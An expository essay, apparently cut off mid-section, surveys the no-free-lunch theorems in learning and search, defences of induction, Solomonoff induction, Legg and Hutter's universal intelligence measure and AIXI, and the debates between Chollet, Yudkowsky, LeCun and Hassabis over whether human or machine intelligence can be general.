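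Continuous problems, such as choosing a temperature from an unbroken range, are an exception for a different reason. Methods tie only if rearranging the points leaves the distribution over functions unchanged, so a point's value can be no more closely related to its neighbours' values than to distant ones. Independent coin flips meet this condition on a finite list of points and on an endless list of separate points, although the endless list allows no uniform distribution over all functions in the ordinary sense. But on a continuous range, independent values would make a function jump so wildly that it had no average over any interval, and the standard theory of random functions excludes such cases. Apart from trivial cases such as constant functions, the remaining random functions have some structure that a method could exploit.

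The continuous result has limited relevance to computers. Wolpert and Macready point out that a digital computer represents numbers with a fixed number of bits, so every search it runs covers a finite set of points. The theorem applies to that set if all functions on it are equally likely, including those that no continuous process would produce. The continuous result is therefore best read as a reason to doubt that all functions are equally likely. It doesn't identify a method that works well everywhere.

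### Experience as a guide to future problems

The most natural reply to the theorems is that people can use the many problems they and their ancestors have solved to learn what kinds of problem to expect. Computer scientists call this *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the tie also holds here. Suppose a series has *N* problems, each with *n* inputs and *k* labels, and the learner has seen the complete solutions of the first *m*. There are *k*ⁿ possible target functions, which we can number. Guessing the next function is then an ordinary prediction problem, in which the inputs are positions in the series and the labels are the functions' numbers. The earlier counting proof therefore applies. There are *k*⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ ways to complete the series, and each possible next function occurs in exactly *k*⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of them.

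For example, suppose the oatmeal eater visits ten houses, each with its own rule for which of the eight kinds are tasty. In the first nine houses, every kind is bad. The tenth house has 256 possible rules, and any given kind is tasty under half of them. If every series of ten rules is equally likely, the first nine houses are no evidence about the tenth.

This result also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures with fixed rules. If the population is a uniform sample, it never improves. Each question has 19 possible answers, so 18 out of every 19 creatures answer wrongly and die, however many earlier questions they have survived.

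A slight initial bias toward the correct rule greatly changes the outcome. Suppose one newborn in a thousand has the correct rule and the rest are a uniform sample. After three days, about 87% of the survivors have the correct rule, and about 88% of those survivors live through the fourth question. Selection can amplify a useful bias very quickly, but some creatures must have it at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules form some simple mechanisms far more often than complicated ones.

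Experience cannot be the original source of all bias, but it can still be an excellent guide for a learner that already has a suitable bias. People are in that position if the world has stable patterns. The meta-learning theorem gives equal weight to every series of problems, and most of these series have no pattern. It doesn't show that the problems people actually meet form a patternless series, which an argument that minds cannot be general would need as a premise.

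### Schurz's defence of induction

Schurz tries to justify induction without assuming anything about which problems occur. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he proposes *meta-induction*, which means tracking how well the available prediction methods have done and relying more on the successful ones. The aim is to keep *regret* low, where regret is how much worse a predictor does than a rival on the same data.

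This idea is mathematically sound, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof for one predictor of this kind. Suppose there are *K* methods, each of which assigns probabilities to what happens next. The combined predictor starts by averaging them equally, then shifts weight towards those that gave higher probabilities to what happened. The probability it gives to a whole history is the average of the probabilities that the *K* methods give, and this average is at least 1/*K* of the best method's probability. If the penalty for giving probability *p* to the actual outcome is log₂(1/*p*), the combined predictor's total penalty exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ *K*. With eight methods, this excess, called the regret, is at most 3, however long the history is and whatever happens in it.

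This guarantee is consistent with the theorems because it is relative to the eight methods. If all eight do badly, the combined predictor may do badly too. When there are two possible outcomes, its predictions are still right half the time on a uniform average over all possible histories. Wolpert accepts the guarantee but groups it with the lopsided contests between searchers, in which one method can have an advantage over another even though their averages are equal. He denies that it solves Hume's problem, because it gives no reason to expect good predictions.

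Wolpert also denies that a single method can succeed, "no matter the course of nature", whenever some method does. His example of the two scientists shows that he is right if success means beating a coin toss, because under some priors anti-cross-validation succeeds and cross-validation fails. Schurz's defence still holds if he claims only that a predictor should do nearly as well as the methods it has access to. Wolpert objects that even this offers little support for real science, where researchers compare few theories at a time and rarely switch between them.

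Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about priors. Schurz objects to a uniform distribution over sequences of outcomes and prefers one that is uniform over frequencies, like the eater who thinks that any number of tasty kinds is equally likely. Wolpert answers that thousands of experiments in statistical physics support the uniform distribution over sequences, because physicists successfully treat all the detailed states of a system as equally likely. But physicists apply this distribution to the states of a system whose laws they already know, so its success there does not show that all possible laws are equally likely.

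Ebtekar and colleagues take up Schurz's argument about access. A method that contains next year's sports results would beat any honest forecaster, but nobody can obtain it today, so losing to it is no failure. The theorems treat such methods the same as all others. If we compare a learner only with methods that someone could use, it may be able to match all of them without being good at every possible task.

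### Justification relative to a model

The theorems treat a learner as a mapping from data alone to a guessed rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods by pointing out that many of them also need a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. For example, *empirical risk minimisation* picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data.

Suppose a method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. Once the model, or set of candidate rules, is fixed, this method depends on data alone and ties with all others, including one that picks the rule with the most errors. But as a general recipe that works with any model that is not too rich, it will probably find a rule almost as good as the model's best if it has enough random examples, which is not true of the opposite recipe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in the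 same way, arguing that it is better than its opposite relative to whatever candidates the user supplies.

Wolpert objects to a common reading of guarantees that fix a target and describe what most samples would look like. A user has one sample and wants to know about the target. Suppose a rule chosen in advance gets 20 out of 20 random examples right, from a billion possible inputs. If the target disagrees with the rule on about half of all inputs, the chance of this is about one in a million. But under a uniform distribution over targets, such targets so heavily outnumber those that mostly agree with the rule that even a perfect score nearly always comes from one of them. To trust the rule because of its score, the user needs some assumption about which targets are likely.

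Breaking the tie does require assuming that the distribution over problems is not uniform, but almost everyone would assume that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the uniform distribution as in effect an assumption that learning is impossible, and see no good reason to adopt it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own defence leaves the choice of model open. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) says that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification, in the sense that it "works well whenever". Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this is a defect. In their view, Hume's argument and much of the discussion of the theorems share the doubtful premise that induction needs a general guarantee that the world suits it. They draw on philosophers who hold that each inference rests on assumptions about its own subject, so that a miller who predicts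 the taste of oats relies on knowledge of oats and needs no principle about nature as a whole.

This answer works well for a statistician who knows enough about a problem to choose a model for it. It works less well for a person or machine that has to move between unfamiliar subjects and choose its own models. Choosing a model is then part of how the system turns experience into predictions, so the whole system again maps data alone to predictions. It has a bias that no user supplied, and how general it can be depends on how many of the world's problems that bias fits.

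## Theories that rank learners by favouring simple environments

A system that moves between unfamiliar subjects needs a bias that suits many of them. One long-standing proposal is to favour patterns that a short computer program can produce. Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction in 1964, and Legg and Hutter used it to define universal intelligence in 2007. If the proposal works, we can rank learners without first deciding which tasks matter.

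### Complexity as program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in a chosen programming language. It applies to anything we can write as a string of 0s and 1s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million 1s, which has a very short description, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe.

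Few strings have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. A target function with two labels can also be written as a string, with one bit for each input. The uniform distribution therefore gives nearly all its weight to functions without any pattern that a learner could use. Lattimore and Hutter consider these functions no more interesting than coin tosses.

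The *invariance theorem* limits how much a string's complexity depends on the language. If a 500-bit program in language A can run everything written in language B, no string is more than 500 bits more complex in A than in B. A bigger practical problem is that no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because some short programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones will eventually stop.

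### Prediction with every program

*Solomonoff induction* starts with every program that prints 0s and 1s, and gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If the programming language is chosen so that no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. As data arrive, we drop every program whose output disagrees with them and predict using the weights of the rest.

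Suppose the oatmeal eater has one bowl each morning and writes 0 for bad and 1 for tasty. The first six bowls are bad. For simplicity, assume only two programs print six 0s at the start. A 3-bit program prints 0s forever, and a 9-bit program prints six 0s and then 1s forever. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/512, so the probability that the seventh bowl is bad is 64/65, or about 98%. Under the uniform distribution, it would be one half.

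Programs can also give probabilities instead of definite answers. The combined prediction is then a weighted average of theirs, and the regret bound from the previous section generalises easily. The average gives any history at least *w* times the probability that a predictor of weight *w* gives it, so with the same logarithmic penalty as before,

total penalty of the average − total penalty of the predictor ≤ log₂(1/*w*).

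When *w* is 2⁻ᴸ, the regret is at most *L* bits. A rival with a 1,000-bit program can therefore outperform Solomonoff induction by at most 1,000 bits in total, whatever the data are and however many predictions are made. Sterkenburg (2026) also states in *Solomonoff induction* that if a computable process generates the data, the method's predictions converge with probability 1 to that process's probabilities.

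No computer can carry out the method that gives these guarantees. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing the outcome that the predictor considers less likely, or either outcome if it considers them equally likely. The predictor gives each outcome that occurs a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1 bit every time. A second predictor can run the first, reverse its preference and give the result a probability close to 1. It is about as fast and has almost no loss. After a million outcomes, its total loss is about a million bits lower, and the gap keeps growing without limit.

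Adding the rival to the average does not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also computable and so has an unbeatable rival of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many such rivals makes the predictor drastically slower without limiting its regret.

Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. We can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but each prediction is a ratio of two sums that are both still growing. The estimate can move up or down, and a user never knows how close it is. Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for when to stop turns the method into an ordinary computable predictor and so loses the guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, if a method has to be something a person or machine could use.

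### Legg and Hutter's measure

Prediction is only part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) looks for common features in ten earlier definitions, mostly by psychologists, and defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To make this exact, suppose that an agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess is an environment that pays for winning. The agent's score is

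Υ(agent) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ × *V*(agent, *e*), taken over all computable environments *e*.

Here *K*(*e*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The measure looks independent of any particular task because it includes every computable environment, not a chosen list. It is also defined without reference to human abilities, so it avoids the circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions of generality. Legg and Hutter do not require memory, language or any other specific faculty, so an agent may succeed by means that people lack.

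The weights fall steeply, however. Perfect scores in a thousand environments of complexity 20 add less than 0.001 to the total. An agent gains more by raising its reward one percentage point in a single environment of complexity 3.

Hutter's ideal agent, *AIXI*, extends Solomonoff induction to action. It considers all computable environments that fit its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this unsurprising because the measure and the agent use the same weighted average of environments.

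Even AIXI does not do well everywhere. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that the environments include a "heaven" that always pays 1 and a "hell" that always pays 0, so no agent can score exactly 0 or 1 overall. AIXI is also not always the best agent for a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that agents with a lot of built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

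### The gain in learning and in search

If simple target functions are more probable than complex ones, learners no longer all have the same average error. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the case where there are two labels and all but a fixed number of inputs have been observed. Their learner predicts "tasty" for the remaining bowls if every bowl so far was tasty, and otherwise does no worse than a coin toss. As the number of inputs grows, the probability of the rule "all bowls are tasty" never falls below a fixed positive value, because its program stays short, while the probability of any rule that makes an exception only for the last few bowls shrinks towards zero. With enough inputs, the learner's average error is therefore below one half.

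Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", because the error may be only slightly below one half. They get much more from a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its data. If a random process selects a small share of the inputs as examples, the learner's error on the others is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the target function) ÷ (number of examples).

For a 1,000-bit target and 10 million examples, this gives an error of about 0.02%. The full bound also contains constants, estimated at around 100 to 500 bits.

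The random selection is important because a preference for simplicity cannot make up for examples that leave out the relevant variation. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If a learner sees only the eight strings beginning with 0, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, proves that search methods also stop tying when long programs are excluded or improbable. The argument uses the closure condition from the previous section. A function such as "the remainder after division by 256" has a short program, but its values can be rearranged in more ways than there are programs within the length limit. At least one rearrangement is therefore missing from the set, so the methods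 no longer tie. Streeter calculates that for functions assigning one of 256 values to each 256-bit input, the limit can be as high as 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, which is about 1% of the number of atoms in the universe and far above the length of any function that anyone could store.

Streeter's result shows only that some methods differ by some standard. As Streeter acknowledges, it does not show that any method beats random search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) also considers search under a simplicity prior.

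There is a limit to how much simplicity can help a searcher. Suppose one of *n* boxes contains a prize. A program that is given *n* can specify any box in about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed overhead of *c* bits. Weighting positions by simplicity therefore gives each one a probability of at least about 2⁻ᶜ/*n*. The resulting distribution includes a uniform part with a total probability of about 2⁻ᶜ, for which every order of opening takes (*n* + 1)/2 boxes on average. Even the best method's average search time therefore grows in proportion to *n*, although the overhead may be large enough to allow a big improvement over random search.

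A learner can predict the contents of the same boxes with at most one mistake by guessing that every unopened box is empty. A simplicity prior can therefore make prediction very accurate while leaving some searches almost as hard as before.

All these gains depend on the assumption that simple functions are more likely. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) acknowledges this, then presents evidence that trained networks are biased towards simplicity.

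### Simplicity depends on the language

The main objection is that an object can be simple in one language and complex in another. In the arithmetic puzzle from the first section, the natural rule *f*(*x*) = *x* and the cubic rule *g* fit the same three observations and belong to equally small families. Which rule has the shorter program can depend on the language, so having the shorter program in one language is not enough to make *f* better.

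But that depends on which commands are built in. Let *d*(*x*) = (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), which is 0 at the three observed points, and suppose two languages both have a command for *d*. One also has a command for *f*, so *g* has to be written as *f* + *d*, while the other has a command for *g*, so *f* has to be written as *g* − *d*. The two cases are symmetrical, like Goodman's "green" and "grue".

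If the longer expression takes 30 extra bits, a learner using the language with *f* favours *f* over *g* by 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. A learner using the other language favours *g* by the same odds. Both learners have the same three observations and prefer short programs, but one expects the rule to send 0 to 0 and the other expects it to send 0 to 9.

Low-degree polynomials are not a neutral standard of simplicity either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the rule that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. It is easy to state, but a learner that looks for low-degree polynomials would do disastrously on it.

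The invariance theorem does help in the long run. If *f* is true, the learner with the unfortunate language incurs about 30 bits of extra loss and then predicts well. That loss is trivial over a million observations but decisive over four. Sterkenburg stresses that for any given string, the ratio between the probabilities two languages assign it can be "literally anything". Any distribution is a simplicity prior in some language, because we can always design a code that gives shorter names to more probable objects.

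Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction works. Its guarantee comes from giving every computable predictor some positive weight. The same class of ideal predictors has other mathematical descriptions that do not involve favouring short programs, so it is unclear what the appeal to simplicity adds.

### How the ideal agent can fail

A predictor with an unsuitable language eventually recovers by learning from the data, but an agent may not, because what it observes depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter use this difference to show how badly AIXI can go wrong. They vary its *universal machine*, a computer that can run every program, which serves as its language.

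In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, every *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is equally good even under a prior that favours simple environments. Suppose an agent lives for *m* steps and has two possible actions at each step. On the machine used to measure simplicity, every program begins with *m* arbitrary bits, and a 1 in a given position swaps the effects of the two actions at that step. All 2ᵐ patterns of swaps take the same number of bits, so the prior gives them equal weight, and the agent's choices make no difference to its expected reward. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps. Still, the example shows that favouring short programs is not enough to rank agents.

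Another machine makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. As long as the agent complies, this environment looks exactly like the normal ones, so experience never reduces its weight. AIXI deviates only if it expects almost no reward from complying. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than the half expected from random guessing.

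This machine can be close to an ordinary one. To make AIXI obey the arbitrary policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. Translating in the other direction can take more bits, because the description has to include the policy.

A score on Legg and Hutter's measure has no meaning until someone chooses the universal machine that defines the measure. For any choice, an AIXI built on some other machine scores as close as we like to the minimum. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores as close as we like to the maximum under some choice of machine.

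Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents when all computable environments count. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it in this setting, which is a stronger form of the worst-case theorem. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the policy does and 0 forever if it does not, so the rival does worse there.

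Attempts to find a natural machine have not succeeded. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily machines simulate each other, but the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI lets it overcome a bad prior in a limited sense, but it then has to try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

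### Rivals with the same information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and try to make this harmless. They give the machine all the information that the learner has, including any other languages the learner can use, rather than looking for a neutral language. A predictor's simplicity then depends on how easily the learner could get hold of it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy can specify it by its title. Likewise, a complicated predictor counts as simple if the learner can download it with a short command.

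Write *q* for the information available to the learner, *p* for the code of a rival predictor and *x* for the data that both have to predict. Let *I* be the number of bits by which adding *p* to *q* reduces the penalty of Solomonoff induction on *x*. It measures how much the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what was already available. Their Theorem 3 is that, apart from a constant,

penalty of Solomonoff induction with *q* − penalty of the rival ≤ *I*.

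The bound holds because Solomonoff induction with access to both *q* and *p* could run the rival, so it would do at most a constant number of bits worse. The benefit of adding *p* to *q* is *I* by definition, so the rival's lead over Solomonoff induction with *q* alone is at most *I* plus that constant.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 future coin tosses. A rival whose code happens to contain the results can win by about 1,000 bits, but only because of that information. Now suppose a rival's code instead contains a million random digits. The older bound would allow it to win by a million bits because its program is so long, while the new bound allows almost nothing because the digits contain no information about the data.

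Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to generate code with much new information about the data. If human designers are computable processes working from *q*, the same limit applies to them, and they cannot expect to design a predictor that does much better than Solomonoff induction with the same information.

In the arithmetical puzzle, this gives a reason to prefer *f*. People can easily write a program that picks *f* after the first observation, but they have no way to single out *g* until they have seen all three. This reason depends on what people have available, so a creature whose brain or computer had *g* built in would have an equally good reason to prefer *g*.

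The result holds for any data and does not require anyone to choose a set of problems, but it depends on the observer. Two observers with different information can have different ideal predictors, and the theorem does not establish which of them will be right. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the ideal predictor may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Schurz defends induction in a similar way, but relative to a list of available methods rather than everything a learner could compute from its information.

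The choice of machine also still matters, because the constant in the theorem depends on it. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a basic machine that people could agree on and that makes these constants small. This is reasonable advice for people who share a world and knowledge of it, but the creature with *g* built in would not accept it.

The theorem also covers less than the debate about general intelligence, because it concerns only prediction. It does not help AIXI when a machine threatens it with hell. If AIXI obeys, it can accurately predict everything it sees and still never find out that the threat is empty. The theorem applies only when predictors are penalised according to the probabilities they assign, whereas the original no free lunch theorem counts wrong answers. If a predictor has to give definite answers, Putnam's adversary can make every one of them wrong. On the same data,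 either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, although neither contains special information. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that such data would not arise naturally, but they leave a general bound to future work.

### The ideal and real learners

Ebtekar and colleagues think their ideal is useful as a standard for real systems. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If the ideal predictor would make the same mistake from the same pictures, the remedy is better information. If it would not, a better general-purpose algorithm may be possible. However, nobody can run the ideal predictor to find out.

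They also describe a computable approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. It competes well with any predictor that is both short and fast, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the predictor's length, reaching a factor of about 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits. Real learners have to leave out almost everything such a method would try, and what they leave out is part of their bias.

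Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating the ideal" means much, because for any computable predictor we can choose a machine and a time limit that make it an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Progress in machine learning would therefore count as approximating the ideal whatever researchers built. As advice, the phrase means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

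That is too dismissive of Theorem 3, which appeared later and does more than recommend an open mind. It shows that, in an exact sense, one predictor can be as good as any other with the same information, on every possible sequence. But Sterkenburg's point holds for any learner that runs on a real brain or computer. When time is limited, two learners with the same information can still differ without bound in how well they predict, and favouring short programs does not determine which of them is better suited to the world.

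## Arguments from the theorems to human minds

The human brain learns with limited time and memory, and with biases that people don't choose. The theorems imply that these biases suit some problems better than others, but they don't establish how many real-world problems the biases suit. Several well-known arguments about human intelligence rest on the assumption that this is already known.

### The problem of being human

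François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems in general designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. One of Chollet's objections was that there is no such thing as solving problems in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the essay at length and answers it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

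Chollet started from the theorem that no problem-solving algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems. If intelligence is such an algorithm, he concluded, we can understand it only relative to a specific problem. He argued that the intelligent systems we know are specialized in this way. The AI systems of 2017 did narrow tasks such as playing Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human".

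The theorem supports the idea that success is relative, since Wolpert showed that a method's expected score depends on how well it fits the task distribution. But it doesn't establish how broad "the problem of being human" is. If that problem includes foraging, contract law, topology and landing an aircraft, then a mind specialised in it is general in the sense most people care about, even though calling it one problem makes it sound narrow. By 2019 Chollet himself was distinguishing all possible problems from those that matter in a universe with our laws of physics.

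Yudkowsky replies that the human problem is much broader than the octopus's, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Natural selection never prepared people for the Moon, but they can function there because it resembles the Earth at a deep level. Electrons have the same charge, and past experience is still a guide to the future. People would fail in a universe without such regularities, and Yudkowsky accepts that human intelligence is not general in that absolute sense.

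In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also dismissed Chollet's use of the theorem. He called the theorem trivial, since it shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and thought that citing it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". The theorem's restriction to random instances matters more than its triviality, because a theorem that is easy to prove can still have important consequences. Aaronson found some of Chollet's other criticisms valuable, but thought none came close to a proof of impossibility. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty of the opposite view.

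Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title, and he did not discuss the theorem. He doubted that "intelligence" was a useful focus, because intelligence alone has rarely explained why some individuals had great influence. But he argued that scientific progress is accelerating because people use its results, such as computer simulations, to make more progress. If he is right, limits on the generality of a single mind need not limit what a growing collection of minds and tools can do.

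### Three ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky's main argument is that we can rank some predictors by generality even though none is good at everything. His example is a coin that may be biased. Before each flip, a predictor gives a probability of heads, and its penalty is log₂(1/*p*), as in the earlier sections.

One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses *Laplace's rule of succession*, which gives heads the probability

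(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2).

This rule gives heads a probability of one half before any flips and 5/6 after four heads in a row. The oatmeal eater who thought every number of tasty kinds equally likely was in effect using it.

The table compares these predictors with one that always predicts 50%. It gives each predictor's expected penalty over 200 flips, in bits, minus that of a predictor that is given the coin's true bias.

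| True probability of heads | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 31.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| 7% | 126.8 | 284.5 | 3.8 |

The 73% rule on a fair coin illustrates how the figures for the fixed rules are calculated. Its penalty is 0.454 bits for each head and 1.889 bits for each tail, an average of about 1.17 bits per flip. A predictor that knows the coin is fair has a penalty of exactly 1 bit per flip. The difference of about 0.17 bits per flip adds up to 34.3 bits over 200 flips.

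Laplace's rule in effect treats all 201 possible numbers of heads as equally likely, so the number of heads contributes log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits, to its penalty. A predictor given the coin's bias still can't predict the exact number of heads, which adds an average of between 4 and 5 bits to its penalty for the first two coins and just under 4 for the third. Both predictors treat all arrangements of a given number of heads as equally likely, so the rest of the penalty is the same for both.

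Over 200 flips, the 73% rule beats Laplace's rule only if the coin's true probability of heads is between about 67% and 79%. Inside that range Laplace's rule loses by at most about 3 bits, and for every other coin it does better. We can therefore call one predictor more general than another, over a stated class of environments, if it comes close to the best possible performance in more of them. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off. When a learner has few candidate rules (only one, in the case of the 73% rule), it is unlikely to fit old data well and new data badly, but it may have no rule that fits even the old data.

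### The price of generality

None of this contradicts the theorems. A fair coin makes all 2²⁰⁰ sequences of 200 flips equally likely, so the middle row of the table is an average over every possible sequence. If we counted wrong guesses, all three predictors would average 100 mistakes. Under the logarithmic penalty, the predictor that always assigns 50% does best, with a penalty of 200 bits. Laplace's rule averages only 2.8 bits more.

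Laplace's rule beats the 50% rule on only about 3% of all sequences, those with at most 84 heads or at least 116. On the other 97% it does worse, but never by more than 3.5 bits. On 200 heads in a row, its total penalty is 7.7 bits, while the 50% rule's is 200 bits. It makes these large gains on a few sequences by giving each of the others slightly less probability.

Yudkowsky ranks people above Laplace's rule because they notice patterns that it misses. If a coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule's estimated chance of heads approaches one third, and its penalty after 200 flips is about 188 bits. A person would soon be almost sure of each flip. A predictor that combines Laplace's rule with other patterns can also learn this sequence. It could give half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and divide the rest equally among the eight patterns that repeat a block of three flips.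 The regret bound from Schurz's defence of induction then limits its penalty to 4 bits on this sequence, and to 1 bit more than the penalty of Laplace's rule on any sequence.

That guarantee holds for the combined predictor, but not for people. Someone who sees patterns in the flips of an ordinary coin might predict them less well than Laplace's rule does, so Yudkowsky's claim that a person is more general needs evidence about how people predict. He puts Solomonoff induction, which no one can run, at the top of his ranking.

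The ranking also depends on a fairly weak assumption about the world. Suppose some coins land heads 7% of the time and all the others are fair. Laplace's rule then beats the 50% rule on average if more than about one coin in 45 is biased, because it gains much more on a biased coin than it loses on a fair one. But Wolpert warned that it's not enough to assume the world differs from a uniform distribution. If some mechanism kept every run of 200 flips within ten heads of an even split, the world would be less random than a fair coin, yet Laplace's rule would lose to the 50% rule every time.

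Yudkowsky assumes that the real world often contains stable, simple patterns, so that a million heads in a row make another head more likely. Past experience supports this only for someone who already expects the past to be a guide, which is Hume's problem again. The participants in this dispute don't deny that the world has such patterns, but they disagree about how many a human mind can pick up.

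### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet argued that human intelligence is specialized for the human body and its surroundings. A newly created human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, he suggested, might not even learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He argued that human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.

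Yudkowsky answers that a built-in expectation can be either permanent or open to correction, and he illustrates the difference with the coins. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 73% rule. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails already counted. That predictor also starts at 73%, but with the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its prediction would typically fall to 29% after 200 flips and 13% after a thousand. Because both rules start with the same prediction, an initial bias is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

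One reply to Chollet's octopus example is that even if human motor control could not adapt to eight arms, people could operate an octopus-like robot from a console or train a neural network to do it. They already drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. This reply counts tools and deliberate reasoning as part of human intelligence, whereas Chollet's example is a narrower test of whether a brain could control an unfamiliar body unaided.

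Chollet also cited children who grow up without human company and later fail to acquire language, although he admitted that such evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compared this with human vision, which does not develop well without visual input in childhood. Brains can evolve to depend on anything that is always present, so they may need company to develop normally. This dependence doesn't show how wide a range of problems a developed brain can handle.

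### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun brought the argument back in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our belief that we are general "simply an illusion".

Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, as the theorems imply, any real, finite system must specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that generality depends on what the architecture could do in principle. A general system, "in the Turing Machine sense", can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, he said, and he described human brains and AI foundation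 models as approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

LeCun replied that the ability to compute something in principle is of little use to a mind that would need an impractical amount of time or memory to do it. In a joint paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues deny that they confused the two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing complete. Even if brains are, they argue, people with finite memory, time and attention still "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

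By this point, the two men no longer disagree about the theorems. Hassabis grants that finite systems specialise, and LeCun's side grants that people can learn a wide range of impressive things. LeCun calls human minds "specialised" by comparing what people can do with everything that is mathematically possible, while Hassabis calls them "general" by considering what people could do without practical limits. Neither comparison measures how well human minds suit the problems people face.

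### Counting what the eye could report

LeCun had already given the mathematical version of his case in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. If each is either active or inactive, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals. To recognise a visual pattern is to answer yes or no for each of them, so the number of possible recognition tasks is

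2^(2^1,000,000).

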